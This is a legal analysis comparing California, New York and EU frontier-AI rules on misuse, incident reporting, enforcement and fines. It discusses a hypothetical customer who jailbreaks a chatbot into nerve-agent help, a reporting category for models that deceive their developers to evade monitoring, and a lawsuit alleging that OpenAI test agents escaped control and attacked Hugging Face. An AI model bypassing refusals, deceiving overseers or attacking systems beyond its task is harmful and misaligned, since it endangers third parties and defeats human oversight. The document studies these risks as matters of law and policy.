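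SB 1047 excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. According to AGORA's copy of the law, SB 53 excludes risks from publicly accessible information if some source that is not a foundation model offers it "in a substantially similar form". The two exclusions could give different results for the same information.

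The exclusion no longer refers to an ordinary person, which helps developers, because a procedure in a specialist journal might be beyond an ordinary person's reach and still be publicly accessible. But the new words about form make the exclusion harder to use. Facts scattered over thirty papers are not in a form similar to a single worked procedure, let alone to a conversation in which the model explains why the last attempt failed. The Assembly committee's September analysis makes the same distinction, noting that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one.

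SB 53 is also stricter about which other sources of the information count. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to a smaller AI model that the bill did not cover. SB 53 rules out every foundation model as a source, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The law does not address chatbot answers copied onto a public website, which might count as an independent source.

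The exclusion applies only to information. It does not cover an agent that orders the chemicals or breaks into the laboratory, even if the instructions were available in a library.

The first RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information, but it required the developer's use, storage or release of the model to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. A developer could have argued that repeating publicly available instructions did not materially enable it. The amended act adopts California's exclusion. The EU Code has no such exclusion, but its references to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" have a similar effect, because repeating well-known facts does little to lower them.

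Another exclusion, in SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a hacker used a chatbot only to translate the menus of a Russian hacking tool, for example, the chatbot's developer would not be answerable for what the tool did. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so official use of a model in a military operation would not count as a catastrophic risk.

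### New York's test for harm by another person

The first RAISE Act limited misuse in a way that none of the other texts does. Its definition of critical harm, published by the New York State Senate, has a special rule for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor". Such harm counted as the result of the developer's activities only if:

- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about
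- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it

Misuse nearly always involves an intervening human, so this rule would have applied to almost every case. The word "probable" could have excluded many of those cases. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that somebody will try to make a weapon, but it is much harder to call a successful mass poisoning a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. A court might have found that outcome probable if the developer knew that a jailbreak reliably produced working recipes and released the model anyway.

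Under the third condition, a harm counts as critical only if reasonable safeguards could have stopped it. A thousand deaths might not have counted if a foreign intelligence service had caused them using methods that no reasonable safeguard would have defeated. Courts in negligence cases similarly ask whether reasonable care would have made a difference, but this test is unusual in a definition that also determines what a safety plan covers. A company writing its protocol would have had to consider, for each type of misuse, whether a court would later find it probable and preventable.

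The amended act dropped the test. It now covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, which need not be probable, that the developer's activities would "materially contribute" to the harm. SB 53 also uses the "materially contribute" standard. For weapons, the current New York law is therefore easier to apply to misuse than the one it replaced.

### Reporting misuse before anyone is hurt

Frontier AI laws and codes define the harms a developer must prepare for separately from the incidents it must report to the authorities. The reporting definitions in the older texts cover much more misuse than those in the newer ones.

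| Subject | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General condition | The incident demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm | Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | None; each entry has its own |
| Use of the model | Unauthorized use "to cause or materially enable critical harm" | Unauthorized use | No entry |
| Model weights | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape | Same | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury |
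| Failed safeguards | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Same | No entry |
| The model's own behaviour | Acting autonomously, other than at a user's request | Same | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; deceiving the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Harm that has happened | No separate entry | Known critical harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised |

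Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, the customer's success in getting help with a nerve agent could have been reportable as unauthorized use or as a critical failure of a technical control. The use was arguably unauthorized because developers' terms typically forbid weapons work. The refusal training that failed is a technical control, although a company might have said that one failure, repaired within the hour, was not "critical". The category for failed controls applies whether a safeguard is classed as safety or security.

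The general conditions differ slightly. SB 1047 required the incident to increase the risk of critical harm, while the New York bill required evidence of an increased risk. A jailbreak often reveals a weakness that the model has had since its release, so under SB 1047 a developer could have argued that the risk had not changed. Under the New York bill, a jailbreak can provide the required evidence by showing that the model is more dangerous than the developer thought. Bill Richling, a spokesperson for the New York bill's sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that reportable incidents "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm".

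Both older texts list "malicious use" among the things that can happen to "the model weights", such as theft and escape. The phrase is awkward because people normally speak of using a model, not its weights. It is better read as referring to someone who has the weights and runs them for a bad purpose than as covering every malicious prompt, although a model does use its weights to compute every answer. The neighbouring words all describe a developer losing control of a file, and both texts cover unauthorized use of the model in a separate entry. SB 1047's first draft also put "malicious use" of the weights in its cybersecurity clause, among examples that mostly concerned theft and escape.

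The choice rarely matters for a customer with an account, because the entry on unauthorized use can cover that customer's conduct. It matters more when a developer has published the weights under a licence that allows any use. Someone who downloads them to design a weapon is using them maliciously, but perhaps with authorization. New York would apparently have required a report if the developer learned of this. California probably would not have, because SB 1047 classed a copy of a model as a derivative and required reports only about derivatives that the developer controlled.

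### Reporting only after a catastrophe

SB 53 removed the entries for unauthorized use and failed controls from its list of critical safety incidents. The only entry that covers misuse in general is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, so it seems to materialize only when harm on that scale occurs. On that reading, a nerve-agent attack that killed three people would not be a critical safety incident, and neither would an attempt that the police stopped.

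A developer should be cautious about relying on this reading, because the law's drafting history contains evidence for and against it. The Assembly committee's September analysis says that one change made for opponents was to limit certain incidents to "those that actually result in harm". But the same analysis gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident developers must report to law enforcement, and a company could detect such help long before anyone released the weapon. The committee also wrote that the reporting system would let potential harms be "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes", which is impossible if a report is due only after the catastrophe.

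Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings describe early warning of dangerous capabilities as one of those purposes. A court could therefore decide that a risk has materialised once someone has a working weapon. But the entry also requires "harm", and a weapon that is stored and unused has not harmed anyone.

One entry in SB 53 requires a report before any harm occurs. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law has no matching entry for a customer who deceives the model into helping with a weapon. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these don't cover customers either.

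The definition of weight theft was narrowed in a similar way. The July draft counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights, or any modification or exfiltration of them, as a critical safety incident. The amendments of 5 September limited this to cases that result in death or bodily injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that exfiltration "should be a huge, huge red flag for authorities".

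The added words may leave developers with few thefts to report. A thief can use a stolen model months later, on machines the developer will never see. If somebody is then hurt, the developer may be unable to connect the injury to the theft. A theft that leads only to financial losses doesn't meet the condition, though losses of more than $1 billion could qualify under the entry for catastrophic risks if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight.

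Tsalidis contrasted California's SB 53 with the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which would have made a theft reportable if it gave evidence of increased risk. But the amended act uses SB 53's four entries, including the requirement of death or bodily injury.

Section 1429 of New York's amended act lets the new office that administers the act consider additional reporting requirements if they would facilitate safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require reports of failed attempts at misuse or of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. A developer might object that the legislature had already defined which incidents to report. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power, and it only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computation threshold.

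### A second definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition is in section 1107 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who raise concerns. This definition covers all foundation models, including those below the computation threshold. It includes access to or theft of model weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", as well as death or bodily injury.

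This affects who has protection but does not widen what companies must report. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer whose whole job is to prevent weight theft from causing financial losses would therefore qualify under the Labor Code's definition, but might not under the other definition.

The added words might even cover theft of the weights by itself. A developer whose weights are stolen has arguably lost valuable property, although it still has its own copy. On that view, theft alone would be a critical safety incident for protecting employees but not for reporting to the state. An employee disclosing the theft would still need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public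 from a catastrophic risk.

### Serious incidents and near misses in the EU Code

Signatories to the EU Code commit to reporting serious incidents in which their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches also count.

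None of these entries requires the model to have acted alone. If a hacker used a chatbot's advice to shut down a power station, the developer would have to report it. The Code also counts exfiltration of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so weight theft is reportable even if no one is injured.

A serious jailbreak that hurts nobody is probably not reportable under the Code as a serious cybersecurity breach. The reporting measure covers breaches that the model's involvement "led to", with exfiltration and cyberattacks as examples, and the Code elsewhere deals with jailbreaking under safety mitigations. The argument for reporting is that Recital 115 of the AI Act treats circumvention of safety measures as a cybersecurity concern, and the Code cites that recital as part of the basis for its reporting commitment. A regulator could make this argument a little more easily if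 the company's own documents classify jailbreak resistance as security.

The nerve-agent customer's failed plan would count as a "near miss" under the Code, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but they have consequences under the Code that they lack under the American laws. A near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its Safety and Security Framework if it is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable, and to update its model report if it seriously undermines the signatory's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the updated report and must send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

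The EU reports also contain more about safeguards. None of the four American texts requires much more in a report than a date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and SB 1047 does not specify even those. A signatory of the Code must eventually provide an analysis of the root cause, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations" and any relevant pattern of near misses, so the AI Office would learn whether the customer got past the refusals, the filter or both.

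### Deadlines and what starts them

| Text | Incident | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and first RAISE Act | Any reportable incident | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| Amended RAISE Act | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that the incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
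| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
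| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights laws | 15 days | Same |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. SB 53 gives companies 15 days from "discovering" an incident but does not define the word. A company that suspects its model helped with an attack might investigate for a month and then say that the 15 days began only when it confirmed the suspicion. New York's deadline starts once the company knows enough to hold a reasonable belief, so a company cannot postpone it by continuing to investigate. From January 2027, a developer covered by both laws will have 72 hours to report an incident to New York and 15 days to report it to California. Most will probably send one report to both states within 72 hours.

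Both states can designate federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to their own and let developers follow those instead. A single federal deadline could eventually replace the two state deadlines.

The 24-hour rule requires a report to the police or another suitable authority only when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk", so there must already be a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that a customer plans to release a nerve agent tomorrow, and nobody has yet been hurt, the wording does not clearly require a report. The committee's bioweapon example suggests that it meant to require one. The committee also says the developer must still file its ordinary report afterwards.

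The EU's reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. To limit how long a company can remain unaware, the Code has signatories review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and others how to report incidents to them. Signatories must also report when they suspect a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The American laws don't list sources to check, although members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state government in California and will be able to in New York.

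The EU reporting periods depend only partly on severity, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes them as depending on it. A company has ten days to report a death but five to report stolen model weights. The shorter periods seem to be for events whose harm can keep spreading while the authorities wait for a report, such as a power grid failure or the theft of a dangerous model.

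The first EU report can leave out the root cause. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

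## What counts as a violation and what must be proved

A developer whose safeguards fail has not necessarily broken the law. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a court would have measured the safeguards against an outside standard, such as reasonable care. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a court would mostly compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own documents. In the EU, a developer must meet the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, and following the Code is one way to show that it does. Under any of these laws, an enforcer would probably lose if it could prove only that a customer had once gotten a chatbot to help with a nerve agent.

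### Reasonable care under SB 1047

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. In the case of the nerve-agent customer, the Attorney General would have had to show that the refusal training fell short of what a careful developer would have done. One successful jailbreak would not have proved this by itself, because careful developers' safeguards sometimes fail too.

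Section 22606(b) of the bill, in the text published by the California Legislature, gives a court four things to consider, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

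A company could not have defended itself just by following a weak protocol, since the court could have considered the protocol's quality, and it could have lost by ignoring an excellent one. The bill also separately required the company to ensure that the protocol was "implemented as written", so an enforcer could have based a case on failure to follow the protocol as well as on carelessness.

The comparison with other developers could have helped either side. If the same jailbreak worked on every leading chatbot, the developer could have argued that nobody knew how to prevent it. But American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court faulted the owner of two tugboats for not equipping them with working radios, even though few other owners equipped theirs.

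SB 1047 would also have produced much of the evidence for such a case. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. If that officer had written that the model often answered disguised questions about nerve agents, and the company had kept selling access without fixing the problem, the Attorney General would have had a strong case.

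The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a developer's violation to someone else, such as a customer, in exchange for access to the developer's products. The developer's terms of use could still have forbidden weapons work, and enforcing that rule would have been evidence of care.

Classifying refusal training as security rather than safety would have changed only slightly what the Attorney General had to prove. The four considerations apply to duties of "reasonable care", the wording of the general safeguards duty, while the cybersecurity clause calls for "reasonable" protections appropriate to the risks. If refusals were cybersecurity protections, the dispute would therefore have been more about how good the protections were than about how carefully the developer chose them. A court would have looked at much the same tests in either case. The heading the developer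 used in its protocol would not have decided which clause applied, because that depended on the meaning of the statute.

### Unreasonable risk under the first RAISE Act

The first RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 1047 contained a similar prohibition alongside its duties of care. A developer can take reasonable care and still release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, for example if it tests the model conscientiously but misses a serious weakness.

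The developer would have replied that a risk is unreasonable only if somebody could have known about it and done something. A court might well have agreed, which would have put the New York standard close to reasonable care. The wording still favoured the enforcer slightly. New York's safeguards duty was to "implement appropriate safeguards", whereas California's was to take reasonable care to implement them, so a New York developer could not defend itself by showing effort alone. New York also had no list of considerations, so both sides would have had more room to argue and less idea of what the court would decide.

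For the nerve-agent customer, the Attorney General would have needed evidence about the model as a whole, because one conversation shows only that the refusals can fail. To prove an unreasonable risk, the Attorney General would have wanted to know how often the jailbreak worked, how much the answers would have helped a real attempt, and whether the developer had a filter or account monitoring that might have caught the customer anyway. The Attorney General would also have had to meet the act's special test for harm by another person.

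The act expressly let developers argue that another person "may be responsible" for a harm. In a misuse case, that would be whoever misused the model. But the clause only preserved the argument, which would have been weak coming from a developer that knew its model's refusals did not work.

Classifying the safeguard as safety or security would not have changed the case. The duty to implement safeguards and the ban on risky deployment covered every kind of measure, and the same maximum penalty applied to every violation of the section. A developer that described its refusals under cybersecurity or any other heading, and then never trained them into the model, would have failed to implement its protocol.

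### Broken promises under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) replaced these standards with a list. Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about its compliance with its framework
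- fails to report an incident as required
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, lists the same four violations. The findings of both laws state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but neither law penalizes a developer for failing to take it.

An enforcer therefore has to find a promise that the developer broke. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running an output filter on any model that can help a trained chemist make a nerve agent. If the filter runs but a customer gets past it with a simple trick, the developer has kept its promise. If the developer also promised that the filter would block 95% of a set of test prompts, and it blocks only 80%, the developer has broken its promise. Switching the filter off to save money also breaks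 the promise, even if no customer notices. As the laws are worded, the enforcer does not have to prove that the developer meant to break the promise or that anybody was harmed.

The word "compliant" gives the enforcer another way to challenge a weak safeguard. Publishing a framework that omitted how the developer applies mitigations would not satisfy the law, because that is one of the required subjects. New York's enforcer can go further, because the framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A sentence about "industry-leading protections against misuse" might pass in California and fail in New York. In both states, though, the enforcer would be objecting to the description, and the company could respond by describing its weak safeguard more fully.

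The rule on false statements may matter more for misuse. The documents released with a new model often include claims about how well it refuses harmful requests. If a transparency report implied that a model reliably refused to help with chemical weapons, while the company's own tests showed it helping in three cases out of ten, the report would probably be misleading, and the enforcer would not need to show that the company had also broken a promise in its framework.

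There is an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement is not protected. The exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its framework, left out a safeguard and announced that it had complied would have a defence for the announcement but apparently not for the missing safeguard. The first RAISE Act was more lenient in this respect, because it prohibited only statements or omissions that the developer made knowingly.

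After a material change to its framework, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The text doesn't settle whether the old promises bind the company until then. Read literally, it allows a company to drop a safeguard on Monday, release a model without it on Tuesday, and tell the public almost a month later. An enforcer could object that the law requires the company to comply with a *published* framework, so the old one applies until the new one is published. That seems the better reading, since otherwise nobody outside the company could know which promises applied on a given day.

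The placement of a safeguard matters under these laws because a company can make different promises in each chapter of its framework. It might promise in the security chapter that the measures there will withstand well-funded criminal groups, but promise in the deployment chapter only to use safeguards "as appropriate". Identity checks on customers would then have to meet a demanding standard if they were listed under security, and almost none if they were listed under deployment. The company's choice of chapter would therefore affect what an enforcer had to prove, which would not have been the case under SB 1047.

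It is also unclear whether every commitment in a framework is enforceable. The laws define a frontier AI framework as protocols for catastrophic risks. If the document also promises to close the accounts of people who write phishing emails, the company could argue that this promise is not part of the framework, because phishing rarely threatens fifty lives or a billion dollars. The enforcer could reply that the penalty applies to any failure to comply with the framework, with no exception for voluntary commitments. A cautious lawyer would avoid the question by moving the commitments on everyday misuse into a separate policy.

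Smaller developers face no penalty under these provisions. The rules on incident reports and on misleading statements about catastrophic risk bind every frontier developer, but the penalty sections apply only to large ones. A start-up that trained a frontier model and lied about what the model refuses to do would have broken the law, but the enforcer would need to find a remedy in another statute.

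### Negligence and the EU AI Act

The AI Office enforces Article 55 of the AI Act, not the Code, so a signatory that departs from the Code can still try to show that it controlled systemic risks by other means. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently". In the nerve-agent case, the Commission would have to establish that the provider had not adequately mitigated a systemic risk and that this failure was at least negligent. This resembles SB 1047 more than SB 53, because the duty to mitigate comes from the Act and a provider cannot avoid liability by promising little.

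For a signatory, the Code supplies much of the missing detail. It requires safety mitigations to be robust enough against jailbreaking, which is specific enough for the Commission to test. The company's model report could also show negligence. If the report conceded that refusals failed against a certain style of prompt, and the company released the model with no other safeguard against such prompts, it could hardly claim that the failure was unforeseen. A company that hid the problem could be in a worse position, since Article 101 also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information.

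Whether refusals count as safety or security affects only which Article 55 duty the Commission would cite. The maximum fine is the same for each duty, and the Commission can cite more than one in the same case.

### What five companies have promised

SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks now has legal consequences. The leading companies had published theirs before the law took effect: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The table describes the 2025 versions.

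| Company | Misuse safeguards | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In a deployment standard, under which safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse | In a separate security standard, which aims to stop most attackers from stealing the weights |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against malicious users, listed apart from safeguards against a misaligned model | Security controls |
| Google DeepMind | Deployment mitigations | Security mitigations, with a recommended level for each dangerous capability |
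| Meta | Mitigations that must bring the risk down before release | Protection against hacking and theft, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Refusals and filters, with a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Information security meant to stop a motivated non-state attacker |

All five kept misuse safeguards largely separate from weight security, much as the EU Code does. None treated refusal training mainly as cybersecurity, although a broad reading of SB 1047 would have.

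The companies' promises differ in how easily an enforcer could prove a violation. xAI's target is a number, so an investigator could run the queries and count the answers. The company still chooses which queries are restricted and how to test them, but once it has chosen, answering 6 in 100 is a failure. Anthropic's standard is demanding, but deciding whether safeguards withstand "persistent" attempts would require expert witnesses, who could disagree. Google DeepMind's security levels are recommendations, so it would be hard to show that falling short of them is a violation. Meta qualifies its promise by what is commercially practicable, so if somebody stole the weights, its lawyers could argue that stronger security was not practicable.

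This gives companies an incentive to keep their targets vague, because the company with the clearest target is the easiest to penalise, even if its target is much less ambitious than a competitor's. Answering almost 1 in 20 dangerous questions about nerve agents is a poor record, since a customer could ask twenty times.

Companies revise these documents, and an enforcer has to use the version that applied at the time of the alleged breach. It may also matter which document a company has designated as its framework under SB 53. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is probably not enforceable as part of the framework. The rule against misleading statements could still apply if the company falsely claimed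 to be keeping such a promise.

### The largest possible fines

The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer that spent $1 billion on computation to train its model and has a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion.

| Text | First violation | Later violation | Must the violation cause harm or danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $100 million | $300 million | Yes |
| First RAISE Act | $10 million | $30 million | No |
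| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Amended RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act | €600 million | €600 million | No |

SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, based on market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with annual turnover below €500 million.

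The maximum penalties in the first RAISE Act, $10 million and $30 million, match what SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model trained from scratch that it covered. SB 1047 covered such models only if the computation cost more than $100 million, and its maximum penalties were 10% and 30% of that cost. For the developer in the table, New York's maximum was a tenth of California's.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is a thousandth of what this developer spent on computation. Even for a company that only just counts as large, with annual revenue of $500 million, it is 0.2% of that revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a company from dropping an expensive safeguard. Publicity might deter it, especially if business customers or insurers read the judgment.

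SB 1047's larger penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Nobody was hurt in the nerve-agent case, so the Attorney General would have had to rely on the imminent-risk condition. The developer could have argued that the danger ended with the arrest, but the violation was the failure to put adequate refusals in place, and the danger from that would have continued for as long as other customers could use the same trick. Without harm or imminent danger, the Attorney General could still have asked for a court order and other relief, but not for the percentage-based penalty.

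The total also depends on what counts as one violation, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act defines. If a company runs three models for 200 days without a filter it promised, an enforcer might count one violation, three or 600. At $1 million each, 600 violations would come to $600 million, about as severe as the EU's maximum. The wording of New York's amended act hints that its drafters did not intend to count by the day. The act sets a separate penalty of $1,000 "for each day" that a developer fails to file a required disclosure statement, but its section on frameworks has no such wording. A company that failed to file the statement for 200 days would owe $200,000, plus any unpaid share of the state's administrative costs.

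SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also allowed the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The penalty sections of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act provide only for monetary penalties. If a company drops a promised filter, the enforcer can seek a fine under these sections but would need another law to get a court order to restore it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both leave other laws in place, and California's Attorney General has since used some of those laws against OpenAI.

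### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of departing from its Preparedness Framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

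OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. These safeguards address misbehavior by the model rather than misuse by customers, but a dispute over refusal training would raise the same legal questions.

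OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy.

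Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, disagreed after reading the documents, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Under the law, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days if the safety report changed what the framework required, but not if the report merely explained the framework.

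A court would have to decide whether to interpret the ambiguity for or against OpenAI. In contract cases, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which here would be OpenAI. Courts also tend to hesitate to penalize someone who could not tell what the rule was, although in this case OpenAI would have written the unclear rule itself. The contract principle seems fairer here, because developers would have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks if ambiguity protected them.

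Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts were uncertain. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used other tests as proxies. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reasonable criticism of the decision to release, but it would be less effective in court, where the Attorney General would have to prove the violation. Doubt about the model's autonomy would therefore help OpenAI, unless the framework required the company to assume the model had long-range autonomy when it could not rule it out.

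Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company only has to adopt a plan of its own choosing and be honest about it. The dispute shows that even this can be hard to enforce when the plan is unclear. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

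### The investigations after the Hugging Face hack

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face led to much more official activity. In a letter of 4 August, a Coalition of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law" and named consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The letter repeated reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of evaluation data. The coalition had 15 members, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

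California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office added that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said at about the same time that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, was also reportedly likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

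California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance (interference with the rights or safety of the community), but not SB 53.

The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had also admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

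Some of the allegations would fit SB 53 quite well. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under SB 53, the state would have to connect such failures to a framework for catastrophic risks or a statement about those risks, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business conduct of any size. That law also prohibits "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

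The choice of law affects what the state can win. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, much less than SB 53's $1 million, but there can be very many violations if a court counts each misleading statement to each customer. More importantly, the state can ask for an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance. A court could then require OpenAI to monitor its tests properly, which it could not do under SB 53's penalty section.

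The suit also depends less on OpenAI's own wording. A public nuisance claim is about whether the company unreasonably endangered the public, so the state can argue that the safeguards were inadequate even if OpenAI never promised better ones. This makes the case closer to SB 1047 than to its replacement, SB 53. Pho reported in September that Wiener had called SB 53's failure to cover the hack a mistake.

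The complaint alleges that OpenAI builds protections against misuse into the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting. There can be good reasons for this, since a tester who wants to know whether a model *can* write an attack learns little if the model refuses to try. But without refusals, the safety of the test depends almost entirely on the test environment and the monitoring. A developer whose framework promised refusals only for released models could run such a test without breaking that promise.

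*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An enforcer needs records of a company's conduct to compare it with the company's promises, but SB 53 does not require developers to keep the detailed test records that SB 1047 would have required.

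## Which authority receives the documents and which can act

In California, a state office receives reports of AI incidents but cannot take developers to court. The Attorney General can sue, but SB 53 does not give them an automatic right to read the full text of a developer's frontier AI framework. New York will divide these roles similarly from January 2027. In the EU, the AI Office receives the full documents and supervises the companies that send them.

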